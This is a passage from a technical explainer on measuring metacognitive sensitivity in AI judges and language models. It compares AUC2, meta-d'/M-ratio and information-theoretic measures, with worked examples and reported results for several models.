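| J1 Llama 8B | 55% | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| Llama 70B | 64% | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 67% | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 78% | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Qwen 32B | 80% | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

The probe cut ECE by 37% to 58% for the six Llama and Qwen judges. It raised AUC2 by 0.02 or less for five of them, and by 0.06 for Llama 8B, whose stated confidence had distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones slightly worse than chance. Llama 70B's ECE fell by about half, but someone using its probabilities to look for mistakes would hardly notice a difference.

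### AUC2 tends to rise with accuracy

The last table also illustrates the main objection to AUC2, which is that it tends to rise with a judge's accuracy. The judges become more accurate from top to bottom, and the AUC2 of their stated confidence rises almost in step. Li and colleagues' results on JudgeBench look similar. All five judges with an accuracy above 88% have an AUC2 of at least 0.774, and those below 80% have at most 0.757. This comparison leaves out Qwen3.6, whose many invalid outputs lower its accuracy but aren't counted in its AUC2. Accuracy is not the only influence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has an accuracy of 87.4% but an AUC2 of only 0.631.

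The same thing can happen within one judge. Li and colleagues tested JEV on RM-Bench, which varies how elaborately the better and worse answers are written. When the better answer was more elaborate, JEV was right 89.4% of the time and had an AUC2 of 0.868. When the styles matched, the figures were 85.4% and 0.833, and when the worse answer was more elaborate, they fell to 76.6% and 0.750. GPT-6's accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% throughout, and its AUC2 between 0.847 and 0.869.

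Signal detection theory predicts this pattern even for a judge that makes full use of its evidence. This is because a larger d' puts more of the correct verdicts far from the criterion, while the remaining mistakes still tend to lie close to it.

This makes AUC2 hard to interpret when judges differ in accuracy. On RewardBench, JEV and GPT-6 Astra are both right on 92.5% of the pairs, and their AUC2 values of 0.875 and 0.894 are close. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra has a higher AUC2 than JEV (0.907 to 0.745), but it is also right on more of the pairs (93.1% to 78.6%). GPT-6 Astra may be better at recognising its own mistakes on these questions, or it may just be better at answering them, and we can't tell which from AUC2 alone.

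## Meta-d': comparing confidence with what the judge's accuracy allows

To tell these two explanations apart, we can compare each judge's confidence with the best confidence a judge of its accuracy could give. Suppose a judge has no lean, reports confidence on a fine scale, and bases that confidence only on the evidence behind the verdict. According to signal detection theory, its AUC2 can be at most about 0.58 if it is right 60% of the time, 0.76 if it is right 80% of the time, and 0.86 if it is right 90% of the time. An AUC2 of 0.76 would therefore be the best possible for a judge with 80% accuracy, but a judge with 90% accuracy could do better.

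Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, used this limit to define meta-d', the d' that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the judge's actual d' gives the M-ratio. *How to measure metacognition* called meta-d' the best measure of type-2 sensitivity then available, partly because it has the same units as d' and can be compared with it directly.

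### How an ideal judge assigns confidence

"Ideal" here means only that the judge bases its verdict and its confidence on the same point on the evidence line, so no information is lost between the two. An ideal judge can still be wrong often, because its evidence is noisy. Besides the usual cut c, it has two more, called type-2 criteria. A point to the right of the upper one, k₁, produces "first" with high confidence, and a point to the left of the lower one, k₂, produces "second" with high confidence. A point between them produces a verdict with low confidence.

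The first-better cluster has its centre at +d'/2 and the second-better cluster at −d'/2. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve to the left of x. A "first" verdict is right if a first-better pair's point falls to the right of c, and it is right with high confidence if the point falls to the right of k₁. The chance of high confidence given a right verdict is the ratio of these two areas:

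P(high confidence | "first", right) = [1 − Φ(k₁ − d'/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d'/2)]

For wrong verdicts, the same two areas come from the other cluster:

P(high confidence | "first", wrong) = [1 − Φ(k₁ + d'/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d'/2)]

The mirror-image formulas for "second" verdicts use the areas to the left of k₂ and c. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) derive both sets of formulas in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*.

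In the running example, d' is 1.68 and c is 0. To give high confidence to 70% of its right verdicts, an ideal judge would put its type-2 criteria at ±0.69. The upper criterion has 56% of the first-better cluster beyond it, which is 70% of that cluster's right verdicts (0.56/0.80 = 0.70). It also has 6.3% of the second-better cluster beyond it, which is 31% of that cluster's wrong verdicts (0.063/0.20 = 0.31). An ideal judge would therefore give high confidence to about 63 of its 200 wrong verdicts, while the judge in the example gives it to 80.

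Applying the d' formula directly to the type-2 rates gives z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.78 for the running example. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) argue against this in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* because the result depends on where the judge sets its confidence threshold. The formula assumes two normal curves, but the distributions of evidence behind right and wrong verdicts are pieces of normal curves, cut off at c. For the ideal judge with d' = 1.68, the formula gives about 0.8 with type-2 criteria at ±0.24, 1.0 at ±0.69, and 1.2 at ±1.55, even though the judge's evidence is the same in each case.

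### Solving the running example

Meta-d' is the d' of an ideal judge that gives high confidence to 70% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. To find it, we can try different values of d', set the type-2 criteria for each so that 70% of right verdicts get high confidence, and check whether 40% of wrong verdicts do too.

| d' of the ideal judge | Type-2 criteria | Right verdicts with high confidence | Wrong verdicts with high confidence |
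|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.39 | 70% | 70% |
| 1.00 | ±0.54 | 70% | 48% |
| 1.34 | ±0.61 | 70% | 40% |
| 1.68 | ±0.69 | 70% | 31% |

The match is at a meta-d' of about 1.34, which gives an M-ratio of 1.34/1.68 = 0.79. The judge in the example picks the better answer 80% of the time, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with a d' of 1.34, which would pick the better answer about 75% of the time.

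As long as the judge has no lean, the 70% and 40% rates determine meta-d' here regardless of accuracy. We can therefore give the same two rates to judges with different accuracies and see how the M-ratio changes. All four judges below have an AUC2 of 0.65 and a meta-d' of 1.34.

| Accuracy | d' | M-ratio | Accuracy of high-confidence verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.27 | 80.3% |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.99 | 84.0% |
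| 80% | 1.68 | 0.79 | 87.5% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.52 | 94.0% |

The 90% judge makes poor use of its evidence when it reports confidence, and the 75% judge makes almost perfect use of it. But most users would still prefer the 90% judge, because its high-confidence verdicts are right much more often. The table shows that a model with a higher d' but a lower M-ratio than another doesn't necessarily do worse when a system acts only on confident answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) says that it would, in a comparison of two hypothetical models with the same calibration error. A low M-ratio means that the judge's confidence could be better without any improvement in its verdicts. This is useful for a developer to know, but it doesn't mean that another judge would be a better choice.

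### Fitting meta-d' to real ratings

The example has only two confidence levels and is perfectly symmetrical, so an ideal judge can match it exactly. Real data rarely allow this. A scale with five levels needs four type-2 criteria on each side of the cut, and no single meta-d' will reproduce every count. Maniscalco and Lau instead choose the meta-d' and the type-2 criteria that make the observed counts most probable. They treat the confidence ratings as multinomial, which means that each verdict independently falls into one of the confidence levels with fixed probabilities, like rolls of a loaded die. The quantity to maximise is:

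log L = Σ n(confidence, better answer, verdict) × log P(confidence | better answer, verdict)

Here n is the number of verdicts in each cell of the table, and P is the ideal judge's probability, calculated from ratios of areas like those above. The sum covers every combination of better answer, verdict and confidence level. Because P is conditional on the verdict, the fit depends only on how the judge distributed its confidence among the right verdicts and among the wrong ones.

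The fit also needs a value for the ideal judge's own cut, because a lean affects how informative confidence can be. Maniscalco and Lau hold c' = c/d' constant, which keeps the cut in the same position relative to the two centres. Suppose a judge has d' = 3 and c = 1, so its cut lies between centres at −1.5 and 1.5. If meta-d' is 1, the ideal judge's centres are at −0.5 and 0.5, and a c' of 1/3 puts its cut at 0.33. Keeping c itself at 1 could be misleading, because the cut would then lie beyond both centres.

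Empty cells make meta-d' hard to estimate. The cautious judge from the AUC2 comparison gave high confidence to 240 right verdicts and no wrong ones. No ideal judge has a rate of exactly zero, so the fit keeps improving as meta-d' rises towards infinity. The usual remedy is to pad the data by adding a small amount to every cell. Adding 0.25 gives the cautious judge a meta-d' of about 3.0 and an M-ratio of 1.8, while adding 0.5 gives about 2.7 and 1.6. The choice of padding shouldn't matter this much, and empty cells are likely to be common with AI judges, since many of them make few errors and rarely use some levels of the scale.

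*HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) uses a Bayesian version of the model, which needs no padding because it can handle a zero like any other count. It starts from a broad prior distribution for the M-ratio and updates it with the counts, giving a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. The model is also hierarchical, so it can fit many subjects together by assuming that their M-ratios come from a common distribution. The estimates for subjects with few trials then draw on data from the rest. The subjects could be a set of AI judges. Fitting them together would suit a question about the whole set, such as whether training a model to judge tends to raise its M-ratio. It would be less suitable for ranking the judges, because it pulls each judge's estimate towards the group average.

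Fleming compared the methods on simulated groups of 20 subjects. With fewer than about 200 trials per subject, the standard methods with padding of 0.25 produced too many false positives, wrongly indicating that the M-ratio differed from its true value. They tended to underestimate the M-ratio when d' was low and overestimate it when d' was high. HMeta-d kept false positives under control down to about 50 trials per subject. But with a high d' and about 20 trials per subject, every method overestimated the M-ratio.

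These are numbers for groups, and measuring one judge takes more data. With 1,000 verdicts, sampling error alone gives the running example's M-ratio a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.0. If the same rates came from 350 verdicts, the number of pairs in the JudgeBench studies above, the interval would be roughly 0.45 to 1.15. That is too wide to distinguish a judge whose confidence uses half of its evidence from one whose confidence uses all of it. Guggenmos (2021) found in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that the M-ratio has poor test-retest reliability at the trial numbers standard in psychology.

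### What values below and above 1 mean

An M-ratio of 1 means that the judge's confidence is as informative as its type-1 sensitivity predicts. A ratio below 1 means that the confidence doesn't reflect some of the evidence behind the verdicts. *How to measure metacognition* describes a value of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence lost.

The M-ratio doesn't show what causes the loss. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with d' = 2 whose confidence came from a noisier copy of the evidence behind its decisions. When the added noise was as large as the original noise, meta-d' fell to 1.07, an M-ratio of about 0.54. But an observer whose confidence thresholds shift from one trial to the next would also have a low M-ratio, and meta-d' can't distinguish the two. Maniscalco and Lau therefore call the measure descriptive, not explanatory. A language model's low M-ratio might have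 another cause, such as having learned to write "90%" after almost any verdict.

A meta-d'/d' ratio above 1 means that the judge used information for its confidence that it did not use for its verdict. Fleming mentions hunches, further processing after the decision, and knowledge of other influences on performance as possible sources. An AI judge that gives its verdict, explains it, and then states its confidence might notice a mistake too late to change the verdict, and lower its confidence instead.

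Difficulty is another source of such information, and probably a common one. *How to measure metacognition* assumes that all trials are about equally hard, but sets of answer pairs usually mix easy and hard ones. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of 500 easy pairs and 65% of 500 hard ones, or 80% overall. It gives high confidence to every easy pair and low confidence to every hard one, so it has high confidence in 475 of its 800 right verdicts (59%) and 25 of its 200 wrong ones (12.5%). Its meta-d' is 2.11 and its M-ratio is 1.25. This judge seems better than ideal, although its confidence doesn't help to find the wrong verdicts among the hard pairs. A high M-ratio can therefore come from recognising hard questions, which many other models could do equally well, rather than from anything specific to the judge's own errors.

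M-ratio can also exceed 1 because the normal curves don't fit. In the AUC2 comparison, the judge that flags rarely gave low confidence to 60 wrong verdicts and no right ones. An ideal judge with the same accuracy would also have to flag about 73 right verdicts to flag 60 of its errors. With padding of 0.25, the rarely flagging judge has an M-ratio of about 3.5. The other two judges in that comparison have the same accuracy and AUC2, but their M-ratios are 0.79 and 1.8. The judges at 1.8 and 3.5 score higher because each has a confidence level at which its verdicts are all right or all wrong, which overlapping normal curves would almost never produce. If an analyst finds a value far above 1 in real data, it makes sense to check the raw counts before concluding that the judge has exceptional insight.

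Even with a good fit, the M-ratio doesn't fully adjust for accuracy. Guggenmos found that it still depends weakly on type-1 performance. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found that it also has a low to medium dependence on the subject's overall confidence.

### Judges that lean towards one position

A single meta-d' covers all of a judge's verdicts. If the judge favours the first slot, its confidence may be less informative when it picks that slot than when it picks the other. Maniscalco and Lau's response-specific meta-d' handles this by fitting the model separately to "first" and "second" verdicts, with the same c' in both fits.

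The leaning judge from the first section had a d' of 1.81 and a c of −0.38. Suppose it gives the following confidence ratings:

| | "First" verdicts | "Second" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 450 | 350 |
| Wrong | 150 | 50 |
| Right with high confidence | 315 (70%) | 245 (70%) |
| Wrong with high confidence | 75 (50%) | 17 (34%) |
| Response-specific meta-d' | 0.87 | 1.78 |
| Divided by d' | 0.48 | 0.99 |

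This judge's confidence is as informative as its evidence allows when it picks the second slot, but only about half as informative as it could be when it picks the first.

The lean alone would not produce this difference. An ideal judge with the same lean would give high confidence to about 35 of the 150 wrong "first" verdicts, but this judge gives it to 75. It may sometimes default to the first slot and still report high confidence. A user of this judge would benefit from checking confident "first" verdicts by swapping the order of the answers, and could mostly trust the confidence of its "second" verdicts.

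A single meta-d' fit would hide a difference between the two responses. In one of Maniscalco and Lau's simulations, confidence was noisier for one response than for the other. The response-specific meta-d' values were 0.77 and 1.56, but the overall value was 1.17, which describes neither response well.

Real judges' leans differ enough for this to matter, as in the *BayesJudge* counts for Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A strong lean also makes the separate fits harder, because the judge picks the other slot less often and so gives few wrong verdicts for it. The leaning judge above gave only 50 wrong "second" verdicts in 1,000 comparisons.

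The two values can differ even when confidence makes full use of the evidence for both responses. Maniscalco and Lau simulated this case with one evidence cluster wider than the other. The response-specific fits, which assume equal spread, gave 1.05 for one response and 2.40 for the other. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco advises assuming equal spread unless the spreads can be estimated without confidence ratings, for example by changing how often each answer is correct. Unequal spread is less of a problem in pairwise judging, where the equal-spread assumption is easier to justify.

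Meta-d' doesn't detect another kind of lean. A judge might report higher confidence whenever it picks the first slot, without its confidence being any less informative within each slot. The fit gives each slot its own type-2 criteria, so this lean changes the fitted criteria but not meta-d'. The lean still harms a user who applies one threshold to all verdicts. Maniscalco and Lau give an example with d' = 2 and no type-1 lean. With type-2 criteria at −1 and 1, the observer gives high confidence to 59% of right responses and 14% of wrong ones. With criteria at −1.5 and 0.76, it still gives high confidence to 14% of wrong responses but to only 54% of right ones. AUC2 would be lower in the second case, while meta-d' would be 2 in both. The user could recover the loss by setting a separate threshold for each slot.

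### M-ratios of three language models

Servajean and Servajean have applied these methods to language models more thoroughly than most. They tested GPT-5 with its default medium reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in its non-thinking mode, and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model did three two-way classification tasks:

- In the sentiment task, the model decided whether a sentence or fragment was positive or negative.
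- In the speech task, it decided whether a sentence came from a spoken or a written source.
- In the deletion task, it decided whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence.

Each model saw one sentence per conversation and gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model classified 10,000 sentences in the speech and deletion tasks and 20,000 in the sentiment task. The sentiment task needed more because d' was above 3. Errors are rare at that level, and simulations had shown that the estimates need more data there. Servajean and Servajean fitted meta-d' with Fleming's Bayesian code.

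| Model and task | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5, speech | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5, deletion | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek, sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek, speech | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| DeepSeek, deletion | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| Mistral, sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
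| Mistral, speech | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Mistral, deletion | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so the confidence was less informative than the model's answers would have allowed. But the ratios are fairly high, and even the lowest, 0.65, means that the confidence reflected about two thirds of the evidence behind the answers.

The sentiment task gives the cleanest comparison between models because all three had almost the same d'. DeepSeek's M-ratio was 0.16 below GPT-5's and 0.20 below Mistral's, and its AUC2 was also the lowest. When accuracy is equal, AUC2 and M-ratio tend to agree, so there is little reason to prefer M-ratio, which is more complicated.

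AUC2 and M-ratio disagree when one model does tasks of different difficulty. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed between tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant, even though its AUC2 ranged from 0.726 to 0.874. The same was true of DeepSeek. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between AUC2 and d' was 0.9, so AUC2 mostly measured how easy the task was for the model, rather than how well its confidence identified errors. Mistral's M-ratio, however, fell from 0.90 on the sentiment task to 0.69 on the deletion task, so a developer can't assume that an M-ratio measured on one task will hold on another.

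d' may not be the only reason for the swings in AUC2. The models used the full confidence scale only in the sentiment task, and Mistral at times used essentially two of the five levels. Using fewer levels creates more ties, which lowers AUC2. Meta-d' avoids this penalty because the ideal judge in the fit uses the same levels equally often.

AUC2 and M-ratio can rank two cases in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had an AUC2 of 0.805 and an M-ratio of 0.69, while Mistral on the speech task had a lower AUC2 (0.668) and a higher M-ratio (0.77). Both differences are statistically significant. DeepSeek's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in absolute terms because the sentiment task gave it much better evidence (a d' of 3.24 compared with 2.30), but Mistral's confidence reflected a larger share of the evidence it had. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair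 to illustrate the problem, and it differs in both model and task, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen in ordinary comparisons.

Some of the smaller differences are uncertain despite the large samples. Servajean and Servajean counted a difference as practically significant only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in log M-ratio was outside ±0.05. GPT-5's lead over Mistral on the speech task (0.87 versus 0.77) didn't meet this standard, and neither did its leads on the deletion task. Mistral's interval on the deletion task runs from 0.58 to 0.81, even with 10,000 sentences. Differences between models may also reflect their settings, since GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek did not.

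One detail may be relevant to judges that lean. On the sentiment task, DeepSeek's and Mistral's answers at the lowest confidence level were right less than half the time, so reversing those answers would have made them more accurate. Servajean and Servajean explain that certain placements of the cuts can cause this. If a judge leans strongly towards the first slot, its "first" verdicts closest to the cut are more often wrong than right, and an informative confidence signal will put them at the bottom of the scale. (This was rare in their data, at under 2% of answers for each model.)

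### Applying meta-d' to pairwise judges

No published study appears to have fitted meta-d' to a pairwise AI judge. Servajean and Servajean's tasks all involve a single sentence. They say that choosing between two alternatives, a common design, makes the equal-spread assumption more plausible, but they didn't test that design. Cacioli fitted signal detection models to language models' answers and left the comparison with meta-d' as a possible extension. The other applications that Servajean and Servajean list include choosing between models and comparing confidence scales. We therefore don't know whether real judges have M-ratios near the 0.65 to 0.90 in the table, and the running example's 0.79 is an invented value.

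Meta-d' suits pairwise verdicts better than it suits many other language model tasks. Fleming says the task must have two possible states of the world and two possible responses, as a pairwise judgement does. For open-ended questions, which have neither, researchers can still label the answers correct or incorrect and fit meta-d', but Servajean and Servajean warn that this may break the method's assumptions. They cite *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) among the works that avoid this approach in such settings. For a judge, the data would be a table counting verdicts by which slot held the better answer, which slot the judge picked, and how confident it was.

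Researchers would need to change how they usually run judges, though. If a judge can call a tie, they would have to force a choice or leave the ties out, and leaving them out removes many of the hardest pairs. Showing each pair in both orders produces two verdicts that are not independent, although the likelihood assumes they are. Resampling whole pairs instead of single verdicts would give more accurate intervals. The mix of easy and hard pairs is a bigger problem, because it can push the M-ratio above 1 for a judge that only recognises difficulty. Fitting meta-d' separately to pairs of similar difficulty would reduce this effect but leave fewer errors for each fit. The best judges make so few errors that this may not be possible on existing benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra made only 24 on JudgeBench, and its accuracy there corresponds to a d' of about 3 if it leaned towards neither verdict. That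 is close to the level at which Servajean and Servajean decided they needed 20,000 sentences.

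## Measures that drop or replace the signal detection assumptions

Some judges' evidence may not follow the equal-spread normal curves that meta-d' assumes. Suppose a judge checks pairs of maths answers line by line, finds the mistake in 600 pairs out of 1,000, and guesses on the other 400. It picks the better answer 800 times, like the judge in the running example. If it gives high confidence only to the pairs it worked out, none of its 200 mistakes has high confidence. Its M-ratio is then far above 1 because normal curves don't fit the counts, as with the judge that flags rarely.

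Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, compare three classifiers that are each right 70% of the time but differ in how the strength of their evidence varies from case to case. The answers and confidence together carry 0.12 bits of information about the correct label if the evidence is equally strong in every case, 0.18 bits if it follows normal curves, and 0.40 bits if it is all-or-nothing, as with the maths judge. Because the normal case lies between the two extremes, Meyen and colleagues doubt that it should be the reference point.

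There is also evidence against the specific model behind meta-d'. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch compared it with ten alternatives in 13 experiments on human perception, and at least one alternative fitted better in each experiment. But the best model differed from task to task, so the results don't support a single replacement.

### Information about correctness

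Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, avoids modelling the evidence at all. His measure, meta-I, is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, which is how much the confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether a verdict is right. The uncertainty about something that happens with probability p is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

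A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. To calculate meta-I, take the entropy of the judge's overall accuracy and subtract the average entropy that remains once we know the confidence:

meta-I = H(accuracy) − Σ P(confidence level) × H(accuracy at that level)

In the running example, the judge is right 80% of the time overall, 87.5% of the time at high confidence and 66.7% at low confidence:

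meta-I = H(0.8) − [0.64 × H(0.875) + 0.36 × H(0.667)] = 0.7219 − 0.6785 = 0.043 bits

The confidence therefore removes about 6% of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

Meta-I can be calculated without fitting a model, even when some cells are empty. The judge in the running example, the cautious judge and the judge that flags rarely all have an AUC2 of 0.65, but their meta-I values are 0.043, 0.090 and 0.151 bits, respectively. Ranking them by M-ratio gives the same order, but two of those M-ratios depend heavily on how much padding the analyst adds.

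Meta-I also rewards a judge for using a fine confidence scale well. Dayan argues that someone who can tell an 80–85% chance of being right from an 85–90% chance should score higher than someone who puts both in one category. In data from a perception experiment, the information kept rising, on average, as the number of confidence levels increased to ten. Meta-d' does not reward these finer distinctions. However, meta-I depends on where the analyst divides the scale, so two judges should be compared using the same rule for dividing it.

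Another drawback is that meta-I ignores what the confidence levels are called. If the judge in the running example swapped "high" and "low", its AUC2 would fall from 0.65 to 0.35, but its meta-I would still be 0.043. A user with some labelled verdicts would notice the swap and correct for it, but a user without them would trust the verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. Meyen and colleagues therefore suggest treating such measures as showing only a potential for metacognition.

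Meyen and colleagues also change what counts as the judge's own accuracy. The judge that flags rarely gave low confidence to 60 verdicts, all of them wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, reversing those 60 would make the judge right 86% of the time. They make such reversals first, because the information was already in the judge's output, and count only what is left as type-2 performance. This judge's meta-I then falls from 0.151 bits to 0.014, which moves it from the best of the three to the worst.

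Meta-I needs only right and wrong verdicts, so it also works for judges that are allowed to call a tie, as long as the researcher decides when a tie is correct. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) proposes two extensions for tasks with many possible responses, and incorrectly says that they equal each other and that they equal Dayan's measure when there are two choices. Meta-U measures the information that confidence shares with the stimulus and response together, which is 0.043 bits in the running example. Meta-I′ measures the information that the response shares with the stimulus and confidence together. It is 0.32 bits, because it also counts the 0.28 bits that the verdicts carry about which answer is better.

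### Correcting for small samples

Estimates of mutual information are too high on average. Even if confidence is unrelated to correctness, chance will make accuracy differ slightly between confidence levels, and any such difference raises the estimate. For N verdicts, the expected overestimate is roughly (number of levels − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With two levels and 1,000 verdicts, this is 0.0007 bits, which hardly affects the running example. With ten levels and 350 verdicts, the size of the JudgeBench set, it is about 0.019 bits, or over 40% of the running example's value.

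The permutation correction estimates this error directly. The analyst shuffles the confidence values among the verdicts, which breaks any link with correctness but leaves the accuracy and the number of verdicts at each confidence level unchanged. The average meta-I over many shuffles is the amount expected by chance, and the analyst subtracts it from the original estimate. The shuffles also provide a significance test, since a judge with informative confidence should have a higher original estimate than nearly all of the shuffles.

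Meyen and colleagues instead simulate new datasets from the observed frequencies, calculate how much the average estimate differs from the original, and subtract that difference from the original. Neither method removes the bias completely, and a corrected estimate can be negative.

### Does dividing by entropy correct for d'?

Meta-I measures sensitivity, so a measure of efficiency has to divide it by something. There are three proposals:

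- Meta-I1r (Dayan) divides by the meta-I of an ideal signal detection observer with the same d'.
- Meta-I2r (Dayan) divides by the entropy of correctness. This is the 6% in the running example.
- Relative metainformation, or RMI (Meyen and colleagues), divides by the largest meta-I that any judge with the same accuracy could have. The maths judge at the start of this section reaches this maximum, which is 0.32 bits at 80% accuracy, so the running example scores 13.5%.

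Dividing by entropy seems to correct for accuracy, because when a judge is nearly always right, there is little uncertainty about whether its verdicts are right for its confidence to reduce. We can test this by scoring ideal judges that differ in d' but all make full use of normally distributed evidence and report confidence on a fine scale. A measure that corrected for d' would give them all the same score.

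| Accuracy of ideal judge | d' | Meta-I (bits) | Meta-I2r | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.016 | 2% | 9% |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.056 | 6% | 20% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 0.103 | 14% | 32% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.123 | 26% | 46% |

Meta-I2r fails this test badly. It nearly doubles between 80% and 90% accuracy, while meta-I without the division rises by only a fifth, so here the division makes the dependence on accuracy worse. Simulations by Meyen and colleagues show the same dependence. RMI rises less steeply. Its range is 0 to 1 at any accuracy, but Meyen and colleagues acknowledge that it still increases with accuracy when the evidence is normally distributed, and they advise interpreting it alongside accuracy.

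Dayan intended meta-I2r for a different use. In one of his simulations, an observer with a d' of 1 received excellent new information after each decision. Its meta-I1r was 12, which is hard to interpret because the original decision is a poor baseline for such well-informed confidence. Its meta-I2r was 0.7, meaning that its confidence removed 70% of the uncertainty about whether its decisions were correct.

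Only meta-I1r gives every ideal judge in the table the same score, and it does so by again assuming normal curves with equal spread. For the running example it is 0.043/0.103 = 0.42, much lower than the M-ratio of 0.79. Part of the gap arises because the judge has two confidence levels, while the ideal judge it is compared with has a fine scale. If the ideal judge also had two levels and gave high confidence to 70% of its right verdicts, its meta-I would be 0.072 bits and the ratio would be 0.61, close to the square of the M-ratio (0.62). So if one judge has an information ratio of 0.6 and another has an M-ratio of 0.8, it doesn't follow that the second judge's confidence is more efficient.

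### The M-ratios that Cacioli withdrew

The first version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported M-ratios for language models answering open-ended factual questions, but the revision withdrew them. An open-ended question has no two-way decision, so there is no separate d' to compare with meta-d'. An analyst who fits the model anyway has to treat "right" and "wrong" as the two states of the world and the confidence levels as the responses. Both d' and meta-d' then measure the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, using the same data. They nearly have to agree, which keeps the M-ratio near 1.

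The remaining differences come from the shape of the curves. A z-ROC curve shows this shape by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) as the threshold moves. If confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, the points lie on a straight line. Its slope is the spread of confidence for wrong answers divided by the spread for right answers, so a slope of 1 means equal spread. In Cacioli's data, the rank correlation between the withdrawn M-ratios and these slopes was 0.95, so the M-ratios mostly measured unequal spread.

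*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cited Cacioli's M-ratio framework as background to a plan to find the subject where a model's confidence is least informative and train the model on that subject alone. Subjects still differed when Cacioli used meta-I2r instead of M-ratio, and science and technology was the weakest for all four models.

The replacement analysis covers 224,000 answers from four open models, which each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model's output more random. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the confidence signal, divided it into eight levels, and corrected it with 2,000 shuffles. The table gives results at temperature 1 on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets, after a correction to the labels.

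| Model | Accuracy | Meta-I2r | AUC2 | z-ROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 | 1.01 |

Meta-I2r varies by a factor of 1.98 across the models. It ranks them in the same order as their gains from abstaining on the less confident half of their answers. Llama-3 Base gains 26.3 percentage points, Llama-3 Instruct 24.4 and Gemma-2 17.4, with Mistral in between.

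This match is weaker evidence for the measure than it appears. AUC2 ranks the models in the same order, so it predicts the gains equally well. With four models, a perfect match would also happen by chance one time in 24. A less accurate model also has more room to improve. Llama-3 Base could gain at most 47.8 points by abstaining on half its answers, and Llama-3 Instruct could gain at most 41.6. Llama-3 Instruct achieved 59% of its possible gain and Llama-3 Base achieved 55%, so their order reverses when gains are measured as a share of the maximum.

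The temperature results are more useful because they compare each model with itself. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, all four models became less accurate, but meta-I2r changed by less than 0.03 for three of them. For those three, lowering the temperature would produce more correct answers without making confidence much better at identifying the incorrect ones.

### What a pairwise verdict supplies

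A pairwise verdict is a choice between two options, which open-ended answers lack. The verdicts alone determine d', while meta-d' depends on how the judge's confidence is distributed across correct and incorrect verdicts. Either can change without the other, so their ratio, the M-ratio (meta-d'/d'), is not fixed.

When the verdict and the confidence come from a single number, as with a reward model's margin, no information can be lost between them. An M-ratio different from 1 would then reflect the shape of the distribution of margins, which could result from a mix of easy and hard pairs.

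Pairwise data also allow a more suitable z-ROC curve. Barrett and colleagues' objection applies to a curve based on right and wrong verdicts, since the evidence behind each is only a piece of a normal curve. Instead, we can order the responses from a confident "first" to a confident "second" and treat each boundary as a possible cut. The running example has three:

| Responses counted as "first" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Implied d' |
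|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "first" only | 0.56 | 0.08 | 1.56 |
| All "first" verdicts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 |
| All except confident "second" | 0.92 | 0.44 | 1.56 |

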